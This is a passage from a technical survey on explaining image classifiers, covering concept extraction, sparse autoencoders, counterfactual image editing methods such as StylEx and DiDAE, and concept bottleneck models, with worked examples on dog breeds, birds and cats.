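A head shape shared by bobcats and lions can't explain how a network tells them apart. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, found this problem with Alaskan malamutes and Siberian huskies, two similar breeds of sled dog. They first extracted six concepts for each breed from a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate distortions of its input. Their method takes up to 60 images that the network assigns to a breed and estimates how much each position in the activation grid contributes to the breed's logit. It sets positions with a negative contribution to zero, weights the others by their contribution and factorises the result. The concepts for both breeds were mainly noses, eyes, ears and fur, and the example crops looked almost the same.

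To contrast the breeds, the researchers collect the activations at the positions that contributed most to "malamute" in one set of images and to "husky" in the other. They train a linear classifier, with weights *v* and constant *c*, to separate the two collections. They then return to the malamute images and rescale the activations *z* at every position:

*z*′ = max(*v* · *z* + *c*, 0) × *z*

Rescaling sets activations at positions on the husky side of the boundary to zero and gives more weight to those further into the malamute side. Factorising the rescaled activations gives six concepts that favour malamute over husky, and repeating the procedure with the breeds swapped gives six that favour husky.

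The new lists differed. Most of the husky concepts still showed parts of a dog's head, including one with larger eyes. Only one of the malamute concepts showed a dog's head. Three others showed feet on grass, grass alone and what looked like the tops of human heads. The researchers suspected a bias because grass and owners are not features of the breed.

They tested it by pasting a person into the lower right corner of 60 images that the network had classified as huskies. The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, and that of "malamute" rose from 0.203 to 0.265. Covering the same area in black instead gave 0.342 for "husky" and 0.189 for "malamute", so losing that part of the picture does not explain the rise. This is good evidence that the pasted person raised the probability of "malamute", but weaker evidence that people in general do, because the person came from a single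 photograph, which the network had classified as a malamute.

Herdt and Otero Baguer also tested more broadly whether the separating direction controls the decision. For random pairs of categories, they moved the activations of images from one category towards the other and kept the best of ten step sizes. In the distortion-resistant network, the average probability of the target category rose from 0.001 to 0.637. In an ordinary ResNet-50 it reached 0.335, and the prediction switched with a probability of at least 0.1 for about a third of the pairs. The linear classifier learns what differs between two sets of activations, but the network's own head does not always respond to that difference.

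### Adding and removing concepts

Insertion and deletion tests check whether the concepts with the highest scores matter to the prediction. An insertion test starts with nothing and adds concepts in order of importance, while a deletion test starts with the full image and removes them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the prediction should recover quickly during insertion and degrade quickly during deletion.

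Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE in this way on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The five most important concepts alone restored accuracy to about 80% of its original level. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. Some of these errors may come from the damage itself, because a photograph with large pieces missing is unlike anything in the training data.

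Fel and colleagues remove concepts from the factorised activations rather than altering the pixels. On more than 100,000 images, the model's output changed faster when they removed concepts in order of Sobol index than in order of TCAV score. This supports using the Sobol index to rank concepts, although the altered activations may be ones that no real photograph would produce.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the network could recognize an animal from the concepts alone. They placed pieces from a category's top four concepts at random on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 categories, including "zebra", the network gave the right answer more than 80% of the time. It could usually identify a zebra from a few patches of skin, without legs or a body in the right arrangement.

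In a harder version, Herdt and Otero Baguer stacked one example crop for each of a category's six concepts, taking the crops only from images that the network had assigned to other categories. The crops for "basketball", for example, came from images classified as balloon, racket, volleyball (two images), wooden spoon and rugby ball. With concepts from the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, the network predicted the intended category for 71.0% of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, compared with 94.1% without the restriction. With concepts from an earlier layer, the figures were 30.0% with the restriction and 56.3% without it.

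The distortion-resistant network did much worse, and at the layer used for the two dog breeds, even the unrestricted test worked for only 22.0% of categories. The original malamute concepts failed this test, with the stacked crops giving "Eskimo dog" a probability of 0.37 and "malamute" only 0.14. The crops for the contrasting concepts raised "malamute" to 0.50. This is a good reason to prefer the contrasting list for this pair, even though the method performed poorly on that network.

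### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can learn thousands of features from a whole collection of images without separating them by category. It has more features than the layer has activations, which helps to separate overlapping directions. In Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, the dictionaries are 8 to 32 times as large as the activation vector. The basic design turns activations *z* into feature values *s*, and then uses those values to rebuild the activations as *ẑ*:

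*s* = ReLU(*E z* + *c*)

*ẑ* = *D s* + *b*

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *E* and *D* are tables of weights, *c* and *b* are constants, and each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all of them to minimise

loss = ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + *λ* Σ |*s*(*i*)|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The number *λ* sets the balance between the two.

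Suppose the activations are (3, 1) and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the matching rows of *E* be (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 1), and all the constants be zero. The dot products of the rows with the activations are 2, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 1. The rebuilt activations are 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The squared error is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. With *λ* = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.30 and the loss is 0.50.

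TopK autoencoders, another variant, keep only the *k* largest feature values and set the others to zero, so the user directly chooses the number of active features. Matryoshka autoencoders, named after nested dolls, reconstruct the activations several times, first from a small group of features and then from larger groups that contain it. Training minimizes the average error across these reconstructions, so the first group must roughly reconstruct the activations on its own. The table shows each variant applied to the same activations.

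| Variant | Active feature values | Rebuilt activations | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2, 0, 1 | (2.6, 0.8) | 0.20 |
| TopK with *k* = 1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2.00 |
| Matryoshka with feature 1 as the first group | 2, then 2, 0, 1 | (2, 0), then (2.6, 0.8) | 1.10 on average |

If a linear head follows the layer, each feature's contribution to the logit can also be calculated. In the earlier example, the cat weights minus the dog weights were (1, 2), and the gap between the logits was 5. Feature 1 contributes 2 × 1 = 2.0 to this gap, and feature 3 contributes 1 × (0.6 + 1.6) = 2.2. The remaining 0.8 comes from the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so a small reconstruction error can account for a sizeable part of a decision.

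To interpret a feature, researchers usually look at the images on which its value is highest. Beattie and colleagues start this way when they search for traits in fish and butterflies. Olson and colleagues instead checked features of DINOv2 against WordNet, a database that arranges the ImageNet categories in a tree. For each feature, they found the smallest branch containing all the categories on which it was active, and measured how much of that branch it covered. Across 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 features covered more than 99% of their branch, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the model's 61,440 original coordinates. One feature covered the whales, and another the sharks and rays.

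These features are far more common than chance would produce, but they make up only about one in a thousand. The others can still be useful. For example, a feature for stripes would be active on both zebras and tigers, so it would match no branch of the tree. DINOv2 is also a general vision model, so an animal classifier built on it might not use its whale feature.

### Features that mix, split or change between runs

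The images that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading when the feature responds to several things that occur together. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that matched the label "sports ball" better than any other did. Its four strongest images all showed tennis, but one contained no visible ball. Another feature, found in a search for birds with orange upperparts, captured the colour but not its location, as three of its four strongest images showed birds with orange undersides.

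A concept can also be split across several features. The attribute "striped belly" may correspond to one feature for stripes and another for the belly region, neither of which matches it well alone. Splitting can be useful because it lets attributes share features, so "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" could all use one feature for yellow. In a related failure called feature absorption, a general feature doesn't activate in some cases that a more specialised feature covers. For example, a "striped" feature might not activate on zebras because a "zebra" feature already represents their stripes. Someone who looked only at the "striped" feature would conclude that the model had missed the stripes.

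Repeating the extraction can also change the dictionary. Training usually starts from random weights, and different sets of directions can rebuild the same activations about equally well, as in the example with three crops. Klotz and colleagues point to Archetypal SAE, a 2025 design intended to make dictionaries more stable. With an ordinary autoencoder, it is sensible to train several dictionaries and check which directions recur. A feature that appears only once may still respond to something real, but it is weak evidence about the units the model itself uses to represent images.

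### Comparing features with annotations

Klotz and colleagues tested the features of sparse autoencoders against labels that people had already given to images. They used the 312 attributes of CUB and the object labels of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The activations came from DINOv2 and from CLIP, a vision-language model. A feature counts as present in an image if its value is above zero. Its precision is the share of those images that have the attribute, and its recall is the share of images with the attribute in which it is active. The F1 score combines the two:

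F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To allow for splitting, they also matched each attribute to a small set of features. Their procedure picks the best-matching feature, then looks for another that covers the images the first one missed. It stops when another feature no longer helps or when the set reaches a fixed size, usually three. Sets matched the annotations better than single features for every type of autoencoder. However, all the types scored well below linear models trained directly on the labels, so the activations contained information about the attributes that the autoencoders had not isolated.

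A larger dictionary has more chances of a lucky match, so even an untrained autoencoder scores higher as it grows. The researchers therefore subtract the untrained autoencoder's score from the trained one's. Some popular measures lack this correction. One, which rates whether a feature responds to similar images, hardly changed when the researchers replaced a trained autoencoder with an untrained one or with random activations.

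A feature that matches annotations of an attribute may still be responding to something that accompanies the attribute. The same team therefore used an image generator to change only one attribute of a bird, such as its breast from solid to spotted. After checks, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one kind of object removed from one image. Blind review suggested that about 10% of the bird pairs were still faulty. For each pair, they checked whether features matched to the new attribute switched on and features matched to the old one switched off.

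The two tests sometimes gave conflicting results. For TopK autoencoders on CLIP's bird activations, agreement with the annotations kept improving as dictionaries grew to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at much smaller sizes and then fell sharply. The large dictionaries apparently contained features that correlated with the attributes in the photographs but didn't depend on them. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, and in their sparsity tests 16 to 32 active features gave the best balance.

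They also measured how often features switched on or off when their matched attributes had not changed. The average was 12% for scenes and 21% for birds, which they describe as low. The rate for birds seems high for measuring fine differences, since about a fifth of the unrelated attributes appear to change when only one attribute should.

### Changing a feature and rebuilding the image

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, interpret a feature by changing it and turning the activations back into a picture. They work with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a vector of activations for each. If feature *k* has the value *s*(*k*) and the direction *d*(*k*), they replace the activations of a patch with

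*z*′ = *z* + (*γ* − 1) *s*(*k*) *d*(*k*)

A *γ* of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. In the worked example, doubling feature 3 moves the activations from (3, 1) to (3.6, 1.8). Adding only the change keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the result. The researchers apply this change to the patches where the feature is strongest, run the rest of the encoder and use a separate decoder to produce an image.

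Increasing a feature and seeing how the image changes can separate properties that occur in the same place. The images that most strongly activated one bird feature showed pale tail feathers, so the feature could have been responding to the colour, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter, which suggests that it responds to colour.

To test whether such pictures improve an explanation, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a model that accepts images, different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it which of two similar new photographs activated the feature more. They tested 1,000 features per dataset, with five pairs of photographs for each feature. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy for features of the vision model DINOv3 on two bird datasets and ImageNet.

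| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 74.1% |
| Strongest images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongest images and rebuilt images | 68.2% | 65.4% | 71.4% |
| Strongest and weakest images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 76.2% |

Rebuilt images helped with birds, but only by one or two percentage points. Adding images in which the feature was weak helped by six or more and needs no decoder, so the easiest way to improve on the usual practice is to look at both ends of the ranking. Written descriptions did worst on the two bird datasets, even though the same model had written them, so some of what a bird feature responds to is lost when it is put into words.

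The interventions are also imprecise. When Gu and colleagues changed single patch features, the monitored feature moved in the intended direction 64.4% of the time. When they adjusted many patch features together to change a feature of the vector that summarises the whole image, that feature moved as intended 87.0% of the time. A single rebuilt picture may therefore show something other than the intended change, so looking for the same visual change across several photographs is safer.

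## Changing one property of an image at a time

A rebuilt image can show which property a feature responds to, but not whether the classifier's choice depends on that property. To find out, a researcher can edit the property in a photograph and run the classifier on the result. If the output changes, the edited photograph is a counterfactual image.

### Why only one property should change

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, give the usual definition: a counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that leads to a chosen output. If *x* is the original image and *x*′ the edited one, a program can search for such a change by minimising

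loss(*x*′) = *λ* × (error in reaching the chosen category) + distance(*x*′, *x*)

The smallest change to an image that flips a classifier's decision is usually invisible to people. An image 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that changing any one of them alters the gap between the "dog" and "cat" logits at an average rate of 0.01 per unit. If a program shifts every number by 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255, in whichever direction favours "dog", the gap moves by roughly 150,528 × 0.004 × 0.01 = 6. If "cat" led by 5, the classifier now answers "dog", though the picture looks the same. The altered image, called an adversarial example, satisfies the definition, but comparing it with the original doesn't show a person how ears or pupils affect the classification.

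Comparing a cat photograph with a photograph of a real dog doesn't show which difference changed the classifier's answer, because the two images differ in ears, muzzle, coat, pose and background. *Explaining in Style* raises the same objection to methods that gradually morph one animal into the other, since they also change many properties at once.

The number of recognisable properties that change therefore matters more than the size of the change. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give the example of a face on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". Faint changes to unrelated pixels would flip the classifier's decision, but a larger change to the mouth alone is easier to understand. Each image edited this way reveals only one influence on the decision, so the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious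 Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* calls for a varied set of edits to each image, which together show everything the classifier relies on.

### How StylEx learns to make the edits

StylEx, a system that Lang and colleagues introduced in 2021, edits images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other: a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real photographs. The generator in StylEx is StyleGAN2, which has many internal settings called style coordinates. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman found in 2020 that a single coordinate often controls a single visible property.

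An ordinary StyleGAN2 trains without the classifier, so it may never learn to draw a detail that the classifier relies on. StylEx brings the classifier into the training. An encoder *E* turns a photograph *x* into a vector *w*, and StylEx appends the classifier's output *C*(*x*) to it. A linear step converts the combined list into style coordinates, from which the generator *G* draws a reconstruction:

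*x*′ = *G*[*E*(*x*), *C*(*x*)]

The classifier's output thus feeds directly into the coordinates that will later serve as controls. The encoder makes it possible to edit real photographs as well as images that the generator has invented. Encoder, generator and discriminator train together on the sum of four losses:

loss = *L*(adv) + *L*(reg) + *L*(rec) + *L*(cls)

The adversarial loss *L*(adv) pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator takes for photographs. The regularisation term *L*(reg) comes from StyleGAN2 and encourages equal steps in *w* to change the image by similar amounts. The reconstruction loss keeps the output close to the input in three ways:

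*L*(rec) = ‖*x*′ − *x*‖₁ + LPIPS(*x*′, *x*) + ‖*E*(*x*′) − *E*(*x*)‖₁

The first part adds up the pixel differences between the photograph and its reconstruction. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing a network's activations for them. The last part requires the encoder to produce nearly the same vector for the reconstruction as for the photograph.

The classifier loss compares the classifier's probabilities for the two images, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

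*L*(cls) = Σ *C*ₖ(*x*′) × ln[*C*ₖ(*x*′) / *C*ₖ(*x*)]

The sum runs over the categories *k*. If the classifier assigns the photograph 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", but the reconstruction 50% for each, the loss is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. The loss is zero when the probabilities match. It therefore penalizes a generator for blurring away a small detail the classifier relies on, even if the pixels barely differ.

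### The AttFind search

After training, a search procedure called AttFind selects the coordinates that affect the classifier's output. To find properties that favour "dog", it starts with photographs that the classifier does not label "dog". It changes each style coordinate in both directions, redraws every image and records how much the "dog" logit rises. If the logit rises on average in both directions, AttFind discards the coordinate as inconsistent.

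AttFind then selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise in the logit. It marks any image whose logit rose by more than a threshold *t* as explained and removes it from the pool. It recalculates the averages on the remaining images and repeats the process until no images are left or it has found *M* attributes.

The table shows an invented example with four cat photographs, three properties and a threshold of 1.0. The entries are changes in the "dog" logit.

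| Edit | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average over all four | Average over images 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.775 | already selected |
| Pupils | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.35 |
| Mouth | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

AttFind selects the ears first, and they explain images 1 and 2. On the remaining two images, the mouth has a higher average than the pupils, so AttFind selects it next, although the pupils had the higher average at the start. The mouth explains image 3. If *M* is 2, the search stops there. If *M* is 3, it adds the pupils and stops with image 4 still unexplained, because no single edit raises its logit by more than 1.0.

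The pupils come last because the image on which they had a large effect, image 2, was no longer in the pool. Removing images from the pool produces a short list that covers many photographs, but the list doesn't rank properties by overall effect. A reader who takes a low position to mean a weak influence will underestimate the pupils.

StylEx can explain a classifier's output for a single photograph in two ways. It can show the edits that have the largest individual effects, or it can keep adding the most effective remaining edit until the predicted class changes.

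### What StylEx achieved in 2021

Lang and colleagues tested StylEx on classifiers that were at least 95% accurate, including one for cats and dogs and another for species of wild cat, both trained on AFHQ. The top attributes for cats and dogs included an open or closed mouth, the shape of the eyes, and pointed or drooping ears.

To test whether people could recognise the attributes, the researchers showed them animations of the edits. Two animations on the left showed the same attribute, and participants had to pick the one on the right that matched. They were right 93.3% of the time for cats and dogs, compared with 65% for a baseline that used Wu and colleagues' method to choose coordinates from a standard StyleGAN2.

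The researchers then changed up to ten attributes in each of 1,000 random images and counted how often the classifier's answer changed. They repeated the test with a generator trained without the classifier, still using AttFind.

| Classifier | StylEx | StylEx without classifier-specific training | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
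| Perceived age of a face | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Signs of eye disease in retinal images | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for the age of faces but a large difference for wild cats and leaves. On retinal images, the generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy eyes, so no edit could show the disease. An edit may therefore have no effect because the generator cannot produce the relevant property, rather than because the classifier does not use it.

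StylEx changed the classifier's answer for a quarter of the cat and dog photographs with ten edits, and for 94% with 40. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the large visual differences between the two animals. The classifier probably relies on many properties that each contribute a little, so giving a cat drooping ears leaves plenty of other evidence for "cat". A short list of properties can describe the effect of each one correctly and still explain only part of the decision. Short lists may work better for animals that look alike. The result for wild cats fits this, though the two classifiers also differ in other ways.

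### The move to diffusion models

StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier, and a person has to look at each coordinate's effect and name it. Its generators also handle only one kind of picture, such as cropped faces. Diffusion models, which now produce most counterfactual images, can draw a much wider range of scenes. They learn by removing noise. During training, a program mixes a photograph *x* with random noise *ε*,

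*x*(*t*) = √*a*(*t*) × *x* + √(1 − *a*(*t*)) × *ε*

where *a*(*t*) falls from near 1 to near 0 as *t* increases, and the network learns to predict the noise. It can then turn pure noise into an image by removing a little at a time. To edit a photograph, a program adds enough noise to hide the details and then steers the removal towards another category.

Steering is difficult because ordinary classifiers perform poorly on noisy images. *FiRe* (2026) credits DiME as the first method to use a classifier's gradients to guide the process. DiME estimates a clean image at every step and passes it to the classifier. According to Oueslati and colleagues, this takes about 1,800 denoising steps for each counterfactual. Later methods avoid much of this work or use a general, pretrained text-to-image model.

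### Editing properties from a list

DiffEx is the method that Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, built on such a model. It works with named properties instead of unnamed coordinates. The researchers gave GPT-4 a few images, of birds for example, and had it list their properties as a tree, in which "beak" might branch into "beak colour" and "beak shape". An existing editing tool for the generator Stable Diffusion XL then applies each property *s* to *N* photographs. DiffEx averages the classifier's scores for the edited versions:

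*f*(*s*) = (1/*N*) Σ *C*(*g*(*x*(*i*), *s*))

Here *g* is the editing tool and *C* is the score for the category of interest. Testing every property would take too long, so DiffEx scores the broad groups first and keeps only the best few. It then tests their branches and keeps a branch only if it scores higher than its parent. This search can miss important properties. For example, if DiffEx keeps two groups, and "beak" scores 0.5, "head" 0.4 and "wings" 0.3, it drops the wings and never tests a white wing bar, even if the classifier relies heavily on it.

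For a bird classifier, changing the colour of the upperparts or the head altered the score by 0.55 on average, compared with 0.38 for beak shape and 0.04 for feather texture. For a classifier of cats and dogs, influential properties included nose colour, whiskers and eye colour. Adding a collar also made the classifier considerably more likely to answer "dog". Kazimi and colleagues suggest that this is because more dogs than cats wore collars in the training photographs. The collar is a valid part of an explanation of this classifier, even though it is not a trait of the animal.

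A study with 35 participants compared DiffEx with StylEx and heatmaps. Participants chose which of four bird attributes an image illustrated, and they were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with heatmaps. However, those who saw the DiffEx images also saw the attribute's name, so the result is weak evidence that the images themselves were clearer.

In a different, more informative study, fifty people rated how well each edit had avoided unrelated changes, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.16 for birds and 3.20 for faces. Both are close to the middle of the scale, though Kazimi and colleagues count them as a success. If an edit to the beak also changes the throat, the change in the classifier's score may come from either, and they acknowledge that such mixed edits can distort the results. They also note that GPT-4's list may lack properties that matter in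 specialised fields.

### Letting the classifier guide the generator

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) works without a list of properties. It uses Stable Diffusion in a mode where the starting noise and the encoded text prompt fully determine the image. A program can therefore calculate how a small change to either would affect the classifier's output, and adjust both to change that output.

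In one case, the task was to turn a photograph of a Walker hound into a redbone, another breed of dog. DiG-IN first finds the noise and prompt that reproduce the photograph. It replaces the breed's name in the prompt and then makes 20 rounds of adjustments to maximise

log *p*(redbone | *x*′) − distance(*x*′, *x*)

The distance counts only changes outside a mask that covers the animal, so the dog can change freely while the background stays much the same. The classifier gave "redbone" a probability of 0.00 when only the name had been changed, and 0.99 after the adjustments. The final image therefore partly reflects what the classifier responds to, not only how the generator depicts a redbone.

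Augustin and colleagues compared DiG-IN with their earlier diffusion method on 30 randomly chosen cases, leaving out those in which either method failed to reach a probability of 0.8. Thirty volunteers judged DiG-IN's images realistic 76.0% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the earlier method. They preferred DiG-IN's images in 59.5% of comparisons and the earlier method's in 18.1%.

These images still change the whole animal, so they do not isolate one property. A variant comes closer by raising or lowering the activation of one unit in the network's last hidden layer. It reverses the mask to protect the animal and let the background change. Raising one unit added sand around a fiddler crab, and lowering it removed the sand. Another unit did the same with dry grass around a prairie chicken. In both cases the classifier's confidence changed sharply, even though the animal hardly changed.

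A related test used a weighted combination of units that earlier work had linked to great white sharks. Increasing this combination in photographs of a fireboat and an alligator altered the surface of the water, and the classifier labelled them "great white shark" although the boat and the alligator were still visible. The reversed mask steers changes towards the background, so this variant is useful for finding background cues but would be a poor way to find traits.

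### Editing one feature at a time

A single edit that pushes an image towards another category tends to change everything the classifier associates with that category. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, for example, the label "blond hair" often goes with "female" and "heavy makeup". An edit that follows the direction in which the "blond" score changes fastest may therefore alter hair colour, makeup and apparent gender together. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) separate these changes by editing one feature at a time.

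DiDAE starts with a trained vision model, which it leaves unchanged. Like Gu and colleagues' method, it moves an image's activations along the direction of one feature, which can come from a sparse autoencoder. It sets the feature to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images. A diffusion model then generates an image from the edited activations, using a separate code computed from the original image to preserve pose, layout and texture. The method is fast because it doesn't need gradients. On a dataset of simple drawn squares, it produced about 48 images per second, compared with 0.02 for the 2025 method of Bender, Herrmann and colleagues.

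To choose features for a given classifier, DiDAE fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from the features. In the running example of a sparse autoencoder, the gap between the "cat" and "dog" logits was 5, and feature 3 had a value of 1 and added 2.2 to the gap for each unit. If the feature's lowest value is 0, removing it reduces the gap only to 2.8, and the answer stays "cat". Changing the answer would require lowering the feature by about 2.3 units, to a value below any found in the real images. In such cases, DiDAE can lower one feature and raise another at the same time, but this makes the explanation less specific.

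When the formula predicts that the classifier's answer will change, DiDAE generates the image, runs the real classifier on it, and passes it back through the vision model. An edit counts as verified only if the classifier's answer has changed and the intended feature has moved in the right direction.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues changed one property at a time in images given to a classifier for freight and passenger railway cars. The feature that dominated the photographs was "trains", which doesn't help tell the two apart. Editing a feature automatically labelled "tracks" changed the classifier's answer in 40 verified cases. The edited image pairs showed that this label was misleading, because the feature represented a central view down a receding track rather than rails in general. The same approach would suit a classifier for two similar animals, such as malamutes and huskies.

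### When the generator supplies the answer

All these methods explain the classifier through images made by a second network, the generator. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that an edited image may reflect the generator's biases or side effects of the search instead of the classifier's decision. Methods that swap patches between real photographs don't need a generator, but *Explaining in Style* notes that their results often look unrealistic.

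The generator built by Oueslati and colleagues shows this habit. It has named concepts that a user can switch on, such as "beard". When they added a beard to pictures of women from CelebA, where bearded women are very rare, the edit succeeded only 1.27% of the time. A rival method succeeded 74.83% of the time, but with visible flaws. The researchers see the low rate as a strength because the generator avoids implausible faces, but it is a weakness for explaining a classifier, since unusual combinations are the best way to separate properties that normally occur together. A generator with the same habit could not draw a tiger with a mane, which would directly test whether a lion classifier relies on manes.

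General text-to-image models have similar problems. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) reports that they struggle to separate visual attributes from the subjects that usually have them. They can also fail to link an animal's name to the animal. When Augustin and colleagues tried to generate a Clumber, a breed of spaniel, Stable Diffusion produced a human.

It is often hard to tell whether the generator or the classifier caused a correlated change. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes edits that were meant to make women look older but also put dark patches on their chins. The paper attributes the patches to the correlation between beards and age in men, and treats them as meaningless artefacts. But if the age classifier has learned to treat a dark chin as a sign of age, the patches accurately explain its behaviour,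 and removing them would hide a fault in the classifier.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) avoids a classifier's biases by not using one. The method compares two sets of images, separates what they share from what is specific to each, and swaps only the specific part. The result shows how the two sets differ, but not which of those differences a particular classifier uses.

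### Checking an edit

The simplest check is to have the generator redraw the photograph without any edit. If the classifier's score changes, part of an edit's apparent effect comes from the redrawing. StylEx reduces this problem through its classifier loss. DiDAE's default method stores enough information to reproduce the original exactly when no edit is made.

A realistic edit can also contain an adversarial pattern. To test for this, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues train a second network to imitate the classifier from different starting weights, then count how many of the successful edits also change the second network's answer. On portraits in which a small copyright tag was correlated with smiling, only 12.4%, 14.8% and 55.9% of the edits from three earlier diffusion methods passed this test, even though a diffusion model had kept the images realistic. Their own method, SCE, reached 100%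 on one type of network and 63.9% on another. SCE has an advantage in this test because it also uses an imitation of the classifier to find its edits. The 2026 paper therefore warns that an edit without any recognisable meaning can still score well if it transfers between the two models.

This check would be useful for StylEx. Its participants could see a consistent change in the ears or mouth, but that does not prove the visible change caused the whole effect. The classifier loss trains the generator to match the classifier's output, and a faint pattern could in principle contribute to that match.

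Neither check shows whether several visible properties changed together. For that, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues measure the change in every labelled attribute and calculate

sparsity = 1 − (average change in the other attributes) / (largest change)

If drooping the ears changes the ear attribute by 4 and the others by 0.4 on average, sparsity is 0.9. If the others change by 2 on average, it falls to 0.5. The score covers only labelled attributes. It would also be high if the edit changed only one attribute, but the wrong one.

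DiDAE's verification has a similar gap, since it confirms that the intended feature changed but not that the others stayed the same. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to confine changes to relevant regions, so an edit to the ears doesn't alter the sofa. But a mask only controls where the image changes, so the colour of the ears can still change along with their shape. People therefore need to inspect the image pairs, as Klotz and colleagues did with their edited birds.

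A more demanding test is to use the edits to repair the classifier. If the edits exposed a real shortcut, training on corrected examples should reduce errors on real photographs where the shortcut no longer works. For the portraits with copyright tags, SCE's edits removed 69.6% of the errors on one type of network, while the three earlier methods removed between 3.0% and 37.8%. In the railway example, a person marked the view down the track as irrelevant, and retraining raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the remaining errors. In the tests with tags, a simulated user who already knew the right answers judged the edits, so an ordinary user might remove fewer errors.

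Real photographs offer the most independent evidence, because the image generator cannot have caused a classifier's mistakes on them. Augustin and colleagues generated images on which two classifiers disagreed and found that one of them, based on the vision-language model CLIP, labelled stone bridges "steel arch bridge". They then searched a large photograph collection for similar bridges, and the classifier made the same mistake on those. It also gave that label to 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set.

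A researcher could test the collar the same way, by comparing the classifier's scores for real cats with and without collars, and likewise for dogs. Cats with collars might also differ from other cats in pose or setting, a problem that editing a single photograph avoids. If both methods show a similar effect, neither the way the generator edits images nor the choice of photographs is likely to explain it.

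## Building a classifier that decides through concepts

Editing the ears or the collar in an image can show that a classifier responds to one property, but an ordinary classifier may combine that property with many others that nobody can name. A concept bottleneck model limits this by first predicting a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as "striped chest" or "white throat", and then predicting the category from those scores alone.

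Researchers built models of this kind for faces and animals as early as 2009, but neural networks that went straight from image to category soon overtook them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the design with modern networks and found that it lost little accuracy.

### Three ways to train the model

A concept predictor *g* turns the image *x* into concept scores *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), and a category predictor *f* turns those scores into a category, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and train each unit to match people's labels for that concept. The model needs these labels only during training.

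In independent training, the category predictor learns from the true concept labels, while the concept predictor learns separately from the images. The category predictor then receives imperfect scores only once the model is in use. Sequential training fits the concept predictor first and trains the category predictor on its output, so the category predictor can give less weight to a concept that the model often gets wrong. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

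loss = *L*(category) + *λ* Σ *L*(concept *j*)

A large *λ* gives priority to predicting the concepts accurately. As *λ* approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose units are named after concepts but may not represent them.

For birds, the researchers used 112 of the 312 attributes in CUB. They smoothed the noisy labels by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow received it. All photographs of a species therefore have the same labels, as *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out. The table gives the 2020 error rates on test photographs.

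| Training | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
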